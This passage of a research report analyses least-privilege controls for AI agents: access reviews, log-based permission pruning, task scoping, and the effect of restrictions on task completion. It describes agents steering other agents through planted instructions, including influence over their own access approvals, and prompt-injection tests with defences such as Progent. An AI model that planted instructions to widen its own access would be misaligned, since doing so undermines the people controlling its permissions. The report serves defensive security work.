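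An agent can also gain reach through other agents. If a weak agent can write to a file that a powerful agent reads, it may be able to steer the powerful agent with false information or a planted instruction. Parisel treats direct messages between two agents as a way for each to influence the other, even when one only delegates tasks, because the reply could also contain planted instructions.

The two problems can occur together. In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests access to a protected resource and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent can write to a queue of evidence that the deciding agent reads. Together, these permissions let the requesting agent influence the decision about its own access. Each may still look reasonable on its agent's list, since one agent has to submit evidence and the other has to read it.

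To find such cases, Parisel draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first could have a significant influence on the second. This requires some point of contact, which is either a resource that the first can write to and the second can read, or a direct communication channel. It also requires the two agents' permissions to span a large enough part of the organisation. Parisel measures the distance between two actions, *a* and *b*, on different resources as

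d(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

The resources form a tree, like an organisation chart. *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that increases with their sensitivity. Two files within one small team have a large *D*, so the distance between them is short, while files in different divisions are far apart.

In the example, the requesting agent can write a market-risk report in Finance and the deciding agent can read a deployment policy in Engineering. Both departments belong to Operations, which has a depth of 1, and *F* is 1.75. The distance is therefore 1.75 × 2⁻³, or about 0.22, which just meets the threshold that Parisel chose for drawing an arrow. Parisel also sets a limit of 0.5 on how much any one agent can span, including what it can reach through others. Both agents are well within this limit, so they would pass if checked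 separately. The method flags the pair because the graph shows that an agent can influence the agent that controls its access.

This is a theory with an invented example, and Parisel reports no measurements from real organisations. The method might produce many false alarms, because it assumes that an agent can exploit every permission of every agent it can reach, although an arrow means only that influence is possible. The distance also does not depend on what an action does, so reading a file and deleting it are zero distance apart. People must also specify which approvals unlock which resources, and the software will miss a dangerous pair if they leave one out.

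Reviewers can use the idea without calculating distances. They can ask whose access the agent can approve, which other agents read what it writes, and who can write the material it reads. The answers won't be on the agent's permission list, so reviewers would also need information about neighbouring agents.

### What the standards require

Many organisations carry out access reviews because regulations require them. Baumer and colleagues list several, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting, the Basel III banking rules and HIPAA, the US law on health information. Two widely used security standards also cover accounts that belong to software.

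SP 800-53 Revision 5, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, includes controls for reviewing both accounts and privileges. AC-2 requires an organisation to assign account managers and to review accounts against its own account rules, at a frequency it chooses. The discussion of AC-2 includes service accounts among its examples. AC-6(7) requires the organisation to periodically review the privileges of the roles or classes of users it has specified, confirm that they are still necessary, and remove or reassign any that aren't.

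PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, has separate rules for reviewing the access of people and software. In version 4.0.1, requirement 7.2.4 calls for a review of user accounts at least once every six months. Requirement 7.2.5.1 covers application and system accounts, and the organisation sets the frequency of those reviews through a risk analysis. Under both requirements, reviewers must check that access is still appropriate and correct any that isn't, and management must acknowledge the result. Both became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

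An agent with its own identity fits most naturally under the rule for application and system accounts. An agent that uses a person's identity is harder to place because it may have no separate account to review. Its access might then be reviewed only as part of that person's, by a manager who is thinking about the employee and may not know the agent exists.

These requirements usefully make someone responsible for reviewing access, but they don't set a standard for how accurate the reviewers' decisions must be. A signed record is good evidence that a review took place, but much weaker evidence that all the remaining permissions are necessary.

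### How often reviewers get it right

Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires an independent record of which permissions are needed, and organisations seldom have one. In the dissertation *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (identity and access management), Kern (2026) reported knowing of no published research on how to determine whether review decisions are correct, apart from the dissertation's own papers.

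The limited evidence from practice suggests that reviewers remove very few permissions. Baumer and colleagues cite a case study from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of the permissions they looked at. Baumer and colleagues also asked ten specialists what percentage of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excess, and the average answer was 22.8%. If both figures applied to the same organisation, and every revocation was correct, its reviewers would have found about one in 19 of the excess permissions. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different places and the second is itself an estimate by experts.

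Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the correct decision for each permission. They recruited 102 participants through a German university, mostly students with a background in business informatics and IT security. Each participant acted as the manager of a fictitious marketing department with three teams, covering graphic design, social media and events. They reviewed 160 permissions, half of which were excess. A one-page document described each team's work and gave enough information to decide every case correctly.

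The participants took 22 minutes on average, and almost all of them improved the department's access overall. But the paper's averages imply that a typical participant left about 19 of the 80 excess permissions in place and removed about 9 of the 80 permissions the teams needed, so more than one decision in six was wrong.

The paper reports a much lower figure for wrong removals, 2.9%, because it divides them by all the permissions the teams lacked after the review, including 232 they never had. Wrong removals come to about 12% of the 80 needed permissions. This figure is more useful to an agent's owner, who wants to know how likely a review is to remove a permission the agent needs.

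The experiment's main purpose was to test preselected answers. One group started with "accept" selected for every permission, another with "reject", and a third with nothing selected. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Preselected answer | Excess permissions left, of 80 | Needed permissions removed, of 80 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 26 minutes |
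| Accept | 21 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 16 | 13 | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "reject" seems to have reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The number of removals differed significantly between the groups, but none of the paper's measures of quality did. The apparent benefit of leaving fewer excess permissions also depends on how it is calculated. Baumer and colleagues calculated the share of each participant's remaining permissions that were excess, then averaged these shares. The average was slightly higher in the "reject" group (22.9%) than in the group with nothing selected (21.0%).

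Participants who spent longer on the review didn't generally make better decisions, but the fastest did poorly. The six who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77.1% on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to having the needed permissions and lacking the unneeded ones. They would have scored 87.2% by leaving every permission as it was. Two participants accepted or rejected everything, matching their group's preselected answer.

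Participants judged their own performance fairly well. Their self-ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with their actual accuracy. Baumer and colleagues therefore suggest asking reviewers how confident they are, since a real organisation has no answer key to check their decisions against.

It's hard to say whether real reviewers would do better than the students. They may know their department well, whereas the students had only just read about an invented one and had little at stake beyond the chance of winning a €100 gift card. But the students had complete information and a manageable list, while hundreds of reviewers in a large organisation may have to decide on hundreds of thousands of permissions, often with unclear names and descriptions. Two of the study's four authors work for Nexis, whose commercial software the participants used. The participants reviewed people's access, so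 the experiment doesn't provide an error rate for reviews of AI agents.

### Why reviewers keep too much

The participants accepted 56% of the permissions, although only half were legitimate. Baumer and colleagues think the reason may be status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. This bias would also explain why preselecting "accept" made little difference, as the participants were already inclined to accept.

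In a real organisation, reviewers have further reasons to keep permissions. If they remove one that somebody needs, people notice the mistake quickly and the reviewers alone are responsible. If they approve an excess permission, probably nobody will notice, and they share the blame with everyone who approved it before. Revoking access can also upset a colleague.

Some of these pressures may be weaker with an agent, because it won't be offended by losing a permission. But the people who depend on the agent will still complain if it stops working, and the reviewer may have little idea what removing a permission would do. SC Media describes managers who have to review agent permissions they didn't request and don't understand. For these managers, approving everything is the easiest way to avoid breakage.

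The 93% approval rate for the permission prompts of Anthropic's coding agent is weak evidence of the same habit in access reviews, because the prompts involve a different decision. A user answering a prompt decides whether to allow an action the agent is trying to take now, usually for a task the user has just set, whereas an access reviewer decides whether the agent should keep a permission for future tasks, when no particular action is waiting for an answer.

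Habit could affect decisions in both prompts and reviews, since someone who has approved fifty similar requests may stop reading the next one carefully. Measuring this effect would require knowing how many of the requests should have been refused. A weakness of both methods is that they tend to present permissions one at a time. Parkinson and colleagues note that approval decisions rarely take account of what the agent already holds or how often it has asked for more.

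### Would better information and shorter lists help?

Reviewers may do badly in these results because their tools are bad. A person who faces thousands of cryptic permission names is unlikely to make good decisions, and might do much better with a clear explanation of a few important cases. Some evidence supports this, although it shows larger gains in speed than in accuracy.

Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface called AuthzMap around the information that reviewers need, and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it made their actions more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another. Faster reviews may therefore not be more accurate, though the study is from 2014 and concerned people's access rather than AI agents' access, so today's tools could perform differently.

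The experiment by Baumer and colleagues suggests how much good advice could help. Each permission had the right answer preselected in one group and the wrong answer in another, so the researchers could regroup the decisions to simulate advice that was always right or always wrong. With advice that was always right, participants would have left about 16 of the 80 excess permissions in place and removed about 7 of the 80 needed ones. With advice that was always wrong, they would have left about 21 excess permissions and removed about 13 needed ones.

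Encouragingly, participants often overruled bad advice. But they also overruled good advice, and would have kept a fifth of the excess permissions even when the software was always right. They had no reason to think the preselected answers were informative, because every preselected answer in their group was the same. People might follow a recommendation more closely if it came with a reason, such as "unused for 90 days". That would help when the recommendation was right, but could make wrong removals more likely in cases like the restore permission.

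The evidence that shorter lists help reviewers is mostly indirect. Participants who took longer tended to report more frustration and mental effort, which suggests that long reviews are unpleasant. But every participant reviewed the same 160 permissions, so the experiment can't show whether people make better decisions when they have fewer to review.

The specialists Baumer and colleagues interviewed favoured grouping reviews, for example by application or by how critical the permissions are. A reviewer can then settle many related cases with one decision. This seems particularly suitable for agents, because asking whether the data-migration agent still has a purpose could settle its entire list of permissions, while a line-by-line review would encourage the reviewer to find a possible use for each one.

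The specialists were less sure about making reviewers work harder on each decision. Having to give a reason can encourage reviewers to reconsider before approving a risky permission, but it can also annoy them. One specialist recalled requiring a note for each permission and said that one reviewer entered question marks every time to get past the check.

In Zluri's survey, companies that automate parts of their reviews reported that errors had fallen by about 37% on average and that reviews took about 38% less time. These are the respondents' own estimates, and Zluri sells such automation. The figure for time is easier to believe, because a company can measure how long its reviews take. To count its reviewers' errors, it would need to know which permissions were necessary.

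## How well does past use predict what an agent will need?

Like an owner's judgement, unused-permission analysis is a forecast, because it assumes that an agent won't need a permission it hasn't used recently. That assumption can be wrong for rare tasks, even if the agent's work never changes.

### What 90 days without use can show

Suppose an agent needs a permission at random moments, *r* times a day on average. The chance that a window of *T* days contains no use at all is

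exp(−*rT*)

If the agent uses the permission once every 90 days on average, *r* is 1/90. The chance of seeing no use is then 72% in a 30-day window, 37% in a 90-day window and about 2% in a 365-day window. The table gives the chances for this rate and three others.

| Average time between uses | 30-day window | 90-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
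| 30 days | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 90 days | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| 365 days | 92% | 78% | 37% |

The 90-day window that AWS and Google use by default catches weekly work very well, monthly work fairly well and rarer work poorly. For a 95% chance of catching a permission, the window has to be about three times as long as the average gap between uses. A permission needed at random times, once a year on average, would require about three years of logs, but Access Analyzer allows at most 365 days.

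These figures rest on three assumptions: the rate stays constant, each use is independent of the others, and the log records every use.

Scheduled work violates the second assumption because its timing isn't random. A job that runs on one fixed day a year falls outside a randomly placed 90-day window 75% of the time, close to the table's 78% for random timing. A 365-day window always includes the fixed job but misses a randomly timed one 37% of the time. Anyone who knows the date of the job can also choose a window that includes it.

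A log is more likely to miss a permission that is used in bursts. An agent that recovers databases might use its restore permission three times in one afternoon and then not for months. If it still averages one use per 90 days, the bursts come every 270 days on average, and the chance that a 90-day window contains no use is 72%, compared with 37% if each use were independent.

Logs can also have gaps. Yadav and Zhang (2020), in *Under the hood*, list changes of project and system outages among the causes.

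The same formula also gives the rates of use that are still plausible after an agent has gone 90 days without using a permission. If the agent needed the permission once a month on average, it would go that long without using it only 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 90 days without use therefore rules out rates higher than about once a month, but not lower ones. A permission that the agent needs every six weeks could still look unused.

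The errors add up when an agent has several rare tasks. Suppose it needs each of ten permissions once a quarter on average, independently of the others. The chance that a 90-day log includes all ten is about 1%, and on average the analysis would propose removing nearly four of them.

A wrong removal does no visible harm until the agent needs the permission. The chance that a permission goes unused for 90 days and is then needed within the next 90 is

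exp(−90*r*) × (1 − exp(−90*r*))

The chance that a permission goes unused during the logged period and is then needed in the first few months after it is cut is highest, at 25%, for permissions with an average gap of about 130 days between uses. For a permission needed once in five years, it is only about 5%. So most of the breakage in those months should come from tasks that happen a few times a year. Very rarely used permissions cause fewer failures, but a single failure can be much more serious if the missing permission is needed to restore a database.

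How much the owner should conclude from silence also depends on whether the agent had any occasion to use the permission. Suppose the owner starts out thinking there is an even chance that the agent needs it, and that the agent never uses permissions it doesn't need. If *q* is the chance of seeing no use from an agent that does need the permission, then after a silent window the chance that the agent needs it is

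*q* / (1 + *q*)

For monthly work and a 90-day window, *q* is 5%, so the owner's estimate should fall from 50% to about 5%. For quarterly work, it should fall only to 27%. If no database failed during the window, *q* for the restore permission is 100%, and the estimate should stay at 50% because the log contains no evidence either way.

### A test on AWS roles

The arithmetic doesn't show how rare or regular real software's needs are. One way to find out is to build a policy from the early part of a log and check whether it would have allowed the later requests. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this at AWS with a tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*.

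The tool takes a policy and a log of the requests that the policy allowed, then looks for the tightest new policy that still allows every logged request and allows nothing the old one refused. To keep the new policy readable, the tool preserves the old policy's structure and changes only the values inside it.

In the paper's example, an instructor named Emma has teaching assistants who download students' work from an S3 bucket and upload graded copies. She doesn't yet know the folder names, encryption keys or network addresses they will use, so she starts with a broad policy and holds a practice run before the term begins. The tool then narrows the policy to fit the requests from the practice run.

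| Task | Emma's first policy | Refined policy |
|---|---|---|
| List files | Any folder in the course bucket | Folders under `fall/` |
| Download | Every operation starting with "Get", on any file in the bucket | `GetObject` only, under `fall/` |
| Upload | Every operation starting with "Put", on any file in the bucket | `PutObject` only, under `fall/grade/` |
| Encrypt and decrypt | Every key operation, on any of the service's keys, from any address | Two operations, on one key, from one range of addresses |

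To refine a policy, the tool matches each request to the first statement in the policy that allows it. For each field in the statement, it finds the narrowest pattern that covers all the matching requests. The assistants asked to list files in the folders `fall/sub/h1` and `fall/grade/t2`. These paths share only the prefix `fall/`, so the refined policy allows everything under `fall/`. Similarly, the tool generalizes three network addresses beginning with 10.226 to all addresses that begin that way.

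The tool deliberately keeps to the kinds of pattern that Emma wrote, so that it also allows requests that resemble the logged ones. A policy that listed only the exact requests in the log would be stricter, but it would refuse requests for any file whose name was not in the log.

Whether that is enough depends on how future use differs from past use. The refined policy would still work for a new student, but if next term's work went into a folder called `spring/`, the assistants would have no access to any of it. D'Antoni and colleagues explicitly assume that the requests in the practice run are representative of what the application needs and that none of them is malicious.

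The researchers tested the tool on 11 roles from four AWS accounts that colleagues had volunteered. The logs covered three consecutive months of 2023, with roughly 65,000 to 322,000 requests per role. The tool removed 76% of the permitted actions on average, and narrowed or removed 88% of the resource entries. One role went from seven actions to four, and another from 235 to two. No role kept more than 20 actions, so each role was evidently used for a few actions, repeated many times.

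The researchers then rebuilt each role's policy from only the first part of its log and calculated the percentage of the role's requests it would allow. Policies built from the first 5% of the log allowed every request for six of the 11 roles, and those built from the first half did so for all 11.

The exceptions came from small samples. One role's policy allowed only 62% of requests when the tool built it from the first 10% of that role's log. The paper's text describes this score as a percentage of all requests, including those used to build the policy, which the policy allows by design. If that description is accurate, the policy allowed only about 58% of the other requests.

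The researchers found that the roles needing more history worked in phases. They created resources or wrote data early in the log, then deleted the resources or moved the data later. An early window would therefore include the permissions for setting up a project but not those for closing it down. Many agents could follow the same pattern, such as one that migrates data for three months and deletes the old copies at the end.

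This is encouraging but limited evidence for log analysis. The study covered only 11 roles, all owned by colleagues of the researchers, so the roles may not be typical of those AWS customers use. If requests arrived at an even pace, half the log covers about six weeks, so the main result is that six weeks of use predicted the next six. D'Antoni and colleagues claim good results only for logs longer than two months. A single quarter of logs also can't show whether a policy would block a task done once a year, such as preparing the annual accounts.

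Scoring a policy by the share of requests it allows can hide serious mistakes. If a role makes 99,999 reads and one restore, a policy that lacks the restore permission scores 99.999%. A perfect score means the policy has every permission the role tried to use in the later period. But a score of 62% doesn't show whether the policy lacked one frequently used permission or a dozen rarely used ones.

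D'Antoni and colleagues also built a version that starts from the permissions a role hasn't used. It adds a rule denying the permissions that Access Analyzer found unused over 180 days. At first it generalised as before, by looking for a pattern that covered every item on the list. Operation names from different AWS services often have no beginning in common, so the only such pattern was a bare asterisk, which would have denied every request. The researchers had to make the tool match operation names exactly. It then removed 57% of actions on average across six roles, but they report no test of whether the roles later needed any of the removed actions.

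This failure shows how the two approaches differ. Generalising from what a role has used leaves it with some extra permissions, while generalising from what it hasn't used can remove permissions for which there is no evidence. The first mistake is much less disruptive on the day of the change.

### How long should the window be?

The AWS test used a single three-month period. A series of studies of people's AWS accounts covers a longer period and compares windows of different lengths. *Automated least privileges in cloud-based web services* (2017) generated policies from 4.3 million log events at a small company and found that this could significantly reduce excess permissions. Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, then defined the task as balancing over-privilege (granting permissions people don't need) against under-privilege (withholding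 permissions they do need).

They compared three ways of generating policies on 5.2 million log entries. The simplest, which they call naive, grants each user whatever that user did during the window. The other two use machine learning. *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System*, a patent application by Sanders and Yue (2020), describes methods of both kinds. The first kind groups users who behave alike and gives each member every permission anyone in the group has used. The second trains a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions learned from the data, to predict which permissions each user will need.

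The naive method is the closest of the three to unused-permission analysis, and it did quite well against the others when the two errors were weighted equally. Its only adjustable setting is the length of the window. A longer window grants more permissions, so it causes fewer refusals but leaves more excess permissions.

A longer window isn't always a better guide. The patent application says that training a classifier on old, less relevant activity can make its predictions worse. It also notes that people use different permissions on weekdays and at weekends. A ten-day window contains only six to eight weekdays, so the method can go further back until it has ten days of the right kind. Similarly, for month-end work, an agent's owner could look at the last six month-ends instead of the last 90 days.

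*Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) tested window length on 16 months of logs from a software company, with 4.7 million events from 38 users. The data is unusually informative because the company's existing policy allowed everything, so the log shows what people did when no permission was missing.

The policies in this study consist of rules about attributes, such as the user, the operation, the type of resource and the place from which the request comes. The program finds combinations of attributes that occur often in the log and turns each into a candidate rule. It scores the rule as

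coverage + *ω* × (1 − over-privilege)

Coverage is the share of the remaining log entries that the rule would allow. Over-privilege is the share of all possible requests that the rule would allow without support from those entries. The weight *ω* expresses how much the administrator cares about excess permissions. The program adds the best rule to the policy, sets aside the entries that rule covers, and repeats until no entries remain.

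The researchers then applied each policy to the period immediately after the window. They measured what share of users' actual requests it allowed, and what share of possible but unused requests. They varied *ω* to plot one share against the other, then calculated the area under the curve, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Observation window | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
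| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

A 30-day window did best, but by a tiny margin. The 7-day and 15-day windows also gave less stable results. Longer windows generally allowed more of the actions people later took, as well as more that they didn't take.

How the program generalised from the log mattered more than the log's length. Sanders and Yue ran the naive method with windows from 3 to 120 days, and its area under the curve was 0.9269, compared with 0.9973 for the attribute rules. With 30 days of data, the attribute rules could allow more of the later requests than the naive method did with 120 days. They could also grant less excess permission than the naive method did with 3 days.

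These scores overstate how well the policies would work for the people using the system. As in the AWS test, frequent requests count for more than rare ones. The company's users made about 290,000 requests a month, so a policy that allowed 99% of them would still refuse around 2,900. The measure of excess also makes the excess look small, because it divides by the number of possible requests. Most of the experiments had 510 million possible requests, so an excess of 1% means the policy allows about 5 million requests that nobody made.

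The study also counts a permission as needed if somebody used it in the later period, and as excess if nobody did. It therefore measures how well past use predicts future use, which isn't quite the same as need. A policy scores higher for allowing a request made by mistake, and lower for keeping an emergency permission that nobody used in that period.

In the paper's data, active users performed an average of 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the whole 16 months. One month therefore included well under half of the actions a typical user performed over the full period. The monthly average was nearly the same at the start and the end, which suggests that people were regularly replacing some actions with others. The comparison is rough because the number of active users rose from 17 to 26, so the three averages don't describe the same people.

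The AWS test by D'Antoni and colleagues also builds policies from earlier requests and checks them against later ones, but it doesn't replicate this work because it uses one three-month log per role and doesn't compare the two errors across windows of different lengths. The result that 30 days is about right therefore comes from one company's users, and the differences between windows are small enough that another company could easily get a different answer.

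### Are agents more like software or people?

Sanders and Yue left out all requests made by software. They explain that these were "very consistent", which made it easy to derive accurate policies directly from the logs. The AWS roles, with their few actions and very many requests, seem to fit this description, but the human users didn't.

An AI agent's needs may be as steady as a conventional program's or as changeable as a human user's. An agent that makes the same backup every night probably behaves much like a conventional program, and 90 days of logs may cover its routine work well. The GitHub assistant gets its tasks from a person, so its needs can't be much steadier than that person's requests. The figures for human users are probably the better guide for this kind of assistant, and by those figures a month of logs would likely miss much of what it will eventually do.

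None of these studies followed an AI agent's permission use over time, so they give no rate of change for the formulas. The tool-choice tests by Yang and colleagues and by Parkinson and colleagues did measure agents, but only in short, separate scenarios. They show how much an agent's choices depend on its model and instructions, but they don't show how those choices change over months of work.

The permissions that ordinary software needs can change too. In *Automatic Least Privilege in AWS*, a talk about how Netflix generates policies from usage data, McPeak calls least privilege "a moving target" because it should follow the scope of the application. A conventional program's scope usually changes when somebody releases new code, which gives the team an obvious time to check its permissions. But an agent's use of permissions can change in several other ways while its policy stays the same.

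The simplest reason past use can fail to predict what an agent will need is a new kind of task. When the GitHub assistant's user moves on from issue summaries to build fixes, the assistant goes from never writing code to writing it several times a day, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier log.

A new model can also change which permissions an agent uses for the same tasks. In the repeat of the tool-choice test, DeepSeek-v3.2 used powerful tools about four times as often as GPT-5.2. If a team switched between these models, the old log would not describe the new agent well. After a switch to GPT-5.2, for example, the log might show heavy use of permissions that the new model would rarely use.

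Changes to the prompt or the tool descriptions can also have large effects, as the privilege labels and the instruction together did for Qwen3.5-397B in the same test. Adding or replacing a tool could shift use more directly, since the new tool may do the old job with a different permission. The agent then stops using the old permission because it no longer needs it, and the new permission has no history of use.

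After an agent is changed, the useful part of its log may be much shorter than the period analyzed. Suppose the analysis covers 90 days, but the team replaced the model 20 days ago. If the new model needs a certain permission once a month on average, there is a 51% chance that it hasn't used that permission yet, compared with 5% over a full 90 days. Twenty days without use rule out only rates above about once a week. The older 70 days are still relevant to tasks that both models would handle in the same way, but the log doesn't show which tasks those are.

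Reviewing a longer period of logs can't protect against needs that don't exist yet. In an invented example, a team changes its agent's model, prompt or tools every six weeks on average, and one change in five creates a need for a permission the agent has never used. New needs would then appear about every 210 days on average, and the chance of at least one in the next 90 days would be 35%, whether the team had reviewed a month of logs or a year. A team could estimate its own numbers from its record of changes and the permission requests that followed them.

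For a busy agent, counting tasks may be better than counting days. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks of the same general kind without using a permission, the 95% upper limit on the share of such tasks that need it is about 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 tasks. An agent that does 300 tasks in a week gives its owner as much evidence about those tasks as one that takes a year to do them. The limit applies only to the kinds of task in the sample, so 300 issue summaries would not show whether the agent needs the permission to fix builds.

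Removing permissions also affects what later logs can show. The users studied by Sanders and Yue could do anything, so their logs recorded their first choice of action. Once an owner removes a permission, later logs can show that the agent still needs it only through refused requests. If the agent finds another way to do the task, the log will show regular use of whatever permission that method requires, and the next analysis will keep that permission. If the agent stops trying, the log will look the same as if the agent had never needed the removed permission, so the owner also has to check the quality of the agent's work.

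## What happens to an agent's work when permissions are cut?

In several experiments, researchers restricted agents and counted how many tasks the agents could still complete. Completion rates fell by 0 to 18 percentage points, depending on what the researchers cut, how they chose it and which model they tested. Most of these experiments tested task scoping rather than permanently removing permissions that had gone unused for months.

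### How often task scoping withholds something needed

Task scoping depends on predicting, before the agent starts, which permissions a task will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested software that predicts this from the text of the request. The test used 600 requests from six departments of an invented company. Each request had a label listing which of 15 broad permissions it needed, such as reading a database, sending email outside the company or making a web request.

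The two main predictors were RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on 500 of the requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that saw only six examples. Each gave every permission a confidence score, and the system granted those that passed a cutoff. The table gives results for the other 100 requests. "Excess risk" is the average number of points per task, with each unneeded permission adding 1, 2 or 3 points depending on how dangerous it is.

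| Cutoffs for high-, medium- and low-risk permissions | RoBERTa: tasks given all they need | RoBERTa: excess risk | Haiku: tasks given all they need | Haiku: excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 84% | 0.97 | 90% | 2.88 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 79% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.91 |
| 0.8 for all | 73% | 0.42 | 78% | 0.67 |

At the middle setting, which Noyan recommends, RoBERTa withheld at least one needed permission from 21% of tasks. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 30%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should wrongly restrict fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

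Both predictors were fairly accurate about individual permissions, but small errors add up when a task needs several. If a task needs three permissions and a predictor correctly grants each one 93% of the time, independently of the others, the task will get all three only about 80% of the time. RoBERTa's wrong refusals were also spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so fixing the errors for one permission didn't help much. When Noyan replaced the prediction for external email with a fixed list of allowed cases, the share of wrongly restricted tasks fell from 21% to 18%.

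Noyan didn't run an agent, so these figures are predictions about refusals. A task might still succeed if the user grants a missing permission on request, or fail for a reason unrelated to permissions.

The study also shows why the amount of access removed can be misleading. Limits on what each department may hold removed 27.9% of the company's permissions, weighted by risk. The RoBERTa predictor removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%. The extra 0.2 points came entirely from two tasks in which the department's limit removed a permission the task needed.

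### Breaking up a dangerous combination

Removing one part of the lethal trifecta can also block legitimate work. Noyan tested how much it blocks, using three rules about risky pairs of permissions. One rule stops any agent that can read uploaded files from making web requests. Another does the same for agents that can read the database, except in the department whose work requires both.

The rules blocked nothing when they ran after the RoBERTa predictor, which never granted a forbidden pair. An organisation might lack such a predictor, or an attacker might bypass it, so Noyan also applied the rules to each department's full set of permissions. The rules then blocked 6% of tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security, 31% in Data and Analytics, and none in the other three departments.

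Almost all of this breakage was unnecessary, because 56 of the 57 tasks blocked across the company would never have used both permissions in the pair that blocked them. In Data and Analytics, for example, 28 of the 90 tasks needed web requests, and none of those 28 needed uploaded files. The rule removed web requests anyway, because every department was allowed to read uploaded files.

Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent works, so that it loses the second permission only after it has used the first. That should avoid breaking the 56 tasks, but this is untested. An owner who removes one permission of a risky pair from a general-purpose agent's standing permissions could easily run into the same problem, because such an agent holds many pairs that it rarely uses together.

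### Taking away root, file and network access

The most direct evidence about completed work comes from Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*. They ran agents based on twelve models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include setting up a web server and compiling software. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three policies.

Under the open policy, the agent ran as root, the Linux administrator account, with unrestricted access to files and the network. The second policy removed only root access. The strictest policy also limited the network to a fixed list of destinations, made files read-only outside a few locations, and prevented the agent from regaining higher privileges.

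Under the strictest policy, all twelve agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models may be due to chance.

The researchers also ran two of the models in both Codex and Grok Build. These are harnesses, programs that connect a model to its tools.

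| Model and harness | Success, open | Success, no root | Success, strictest | Cost of 89 tasks, open | Cost of 89 tasks, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok Build | 34.5% | 27.3% | 25.5% | $12.85 | $10.26 |
| Grok 4.5, Codex | 76.8% | 65.5% | 62.9% | $61.69 | $122.32 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |

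Removing root accounts for most of the drop in success, including at least 80% of it in each of the first three rows. In the fourth, the agent did slightly better under the strictest policy than when it lost only root, probably by chance. The order of the cuts affects these results, because a task that already fails without root can't fail again when the agent also loses network access. The file and network limits might have appeared more harmful if the researchers had imposed them first.

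Grok 4.5's success rate in its own harness barely changed between the open policy and the strictest one, but its cost divided by the number of completed tasks rose from about $0.63 to $1.85. For Luna in Codex, that figure rose from $0.21 to $0.32. An owner who monitors only completed tasks could therefore miss a large part of the damage.

Some of the lost tasks were impossible under the policy. Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each of the 89 tasks still had a solution, and found none for seven. For another 32, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked, but the researchers could write one that obeyed the policy. The seven impossible tasks make up 7.9% of the benchmark, so they could account for all of Grok 4.5's loss but less than half of Claude Sonnet 5's. Most of Sonnet's extra failures must have been on tasks it could still, in principle, have completed.

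The benchmark also gave no credit for some valid work. In one task, the original checking program gave every agent zero under the strictest policy, but a corrected version credited 80.6% of attempts. Correcting another task raised its score from zero to 19.4%. Uncorrected, the two errors would have exaggerated the average loss by about one percentage point.

### Limiting whole tools or only their arguments

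An administrator can remove a tool or limit its arguments, which are the details the agent fills in when it calls the tool. For instance, an agent might be allowed to send Slack messages only to Alice. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that sets such limits for each task.

A language model first reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules and refuses anything they don't allow. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls allowed by the current rules and A(P′) the set allowed by the new ones, the system accepts the change automatically only if

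A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change requires approval, by default from a person, if the new rules would allow anything the old ones refused. Only 6% of the proposed changes required approval.

The main test used agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Some tasks contained planted instructions meant to misdirect the agent. The rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and *Progent* reports that task completion was maintained, both with and without an attack. In tests of other models, completion without an attack was unchanged or slightly lower.

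The same test included a simpler defence that removed every tool a language model predicted the task wouldn't need. It reduced task completion more and stopped fewer attacks. This makes sense, because a filter that ignores a tool's arguments can only block all uses of the tool or allow all of them. If a task requires paying one bill, the filter must either block that payment or allow payments to anyone.

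It may help to adjust an agent's tools as it works. In *AgenTRIM*, also tested on AgentDojo, Betser, Bose and Giloni (2026) adjusted the available tools at every step and checked each call. They report that this greatly reduced successful attacks while keeping task performance high.

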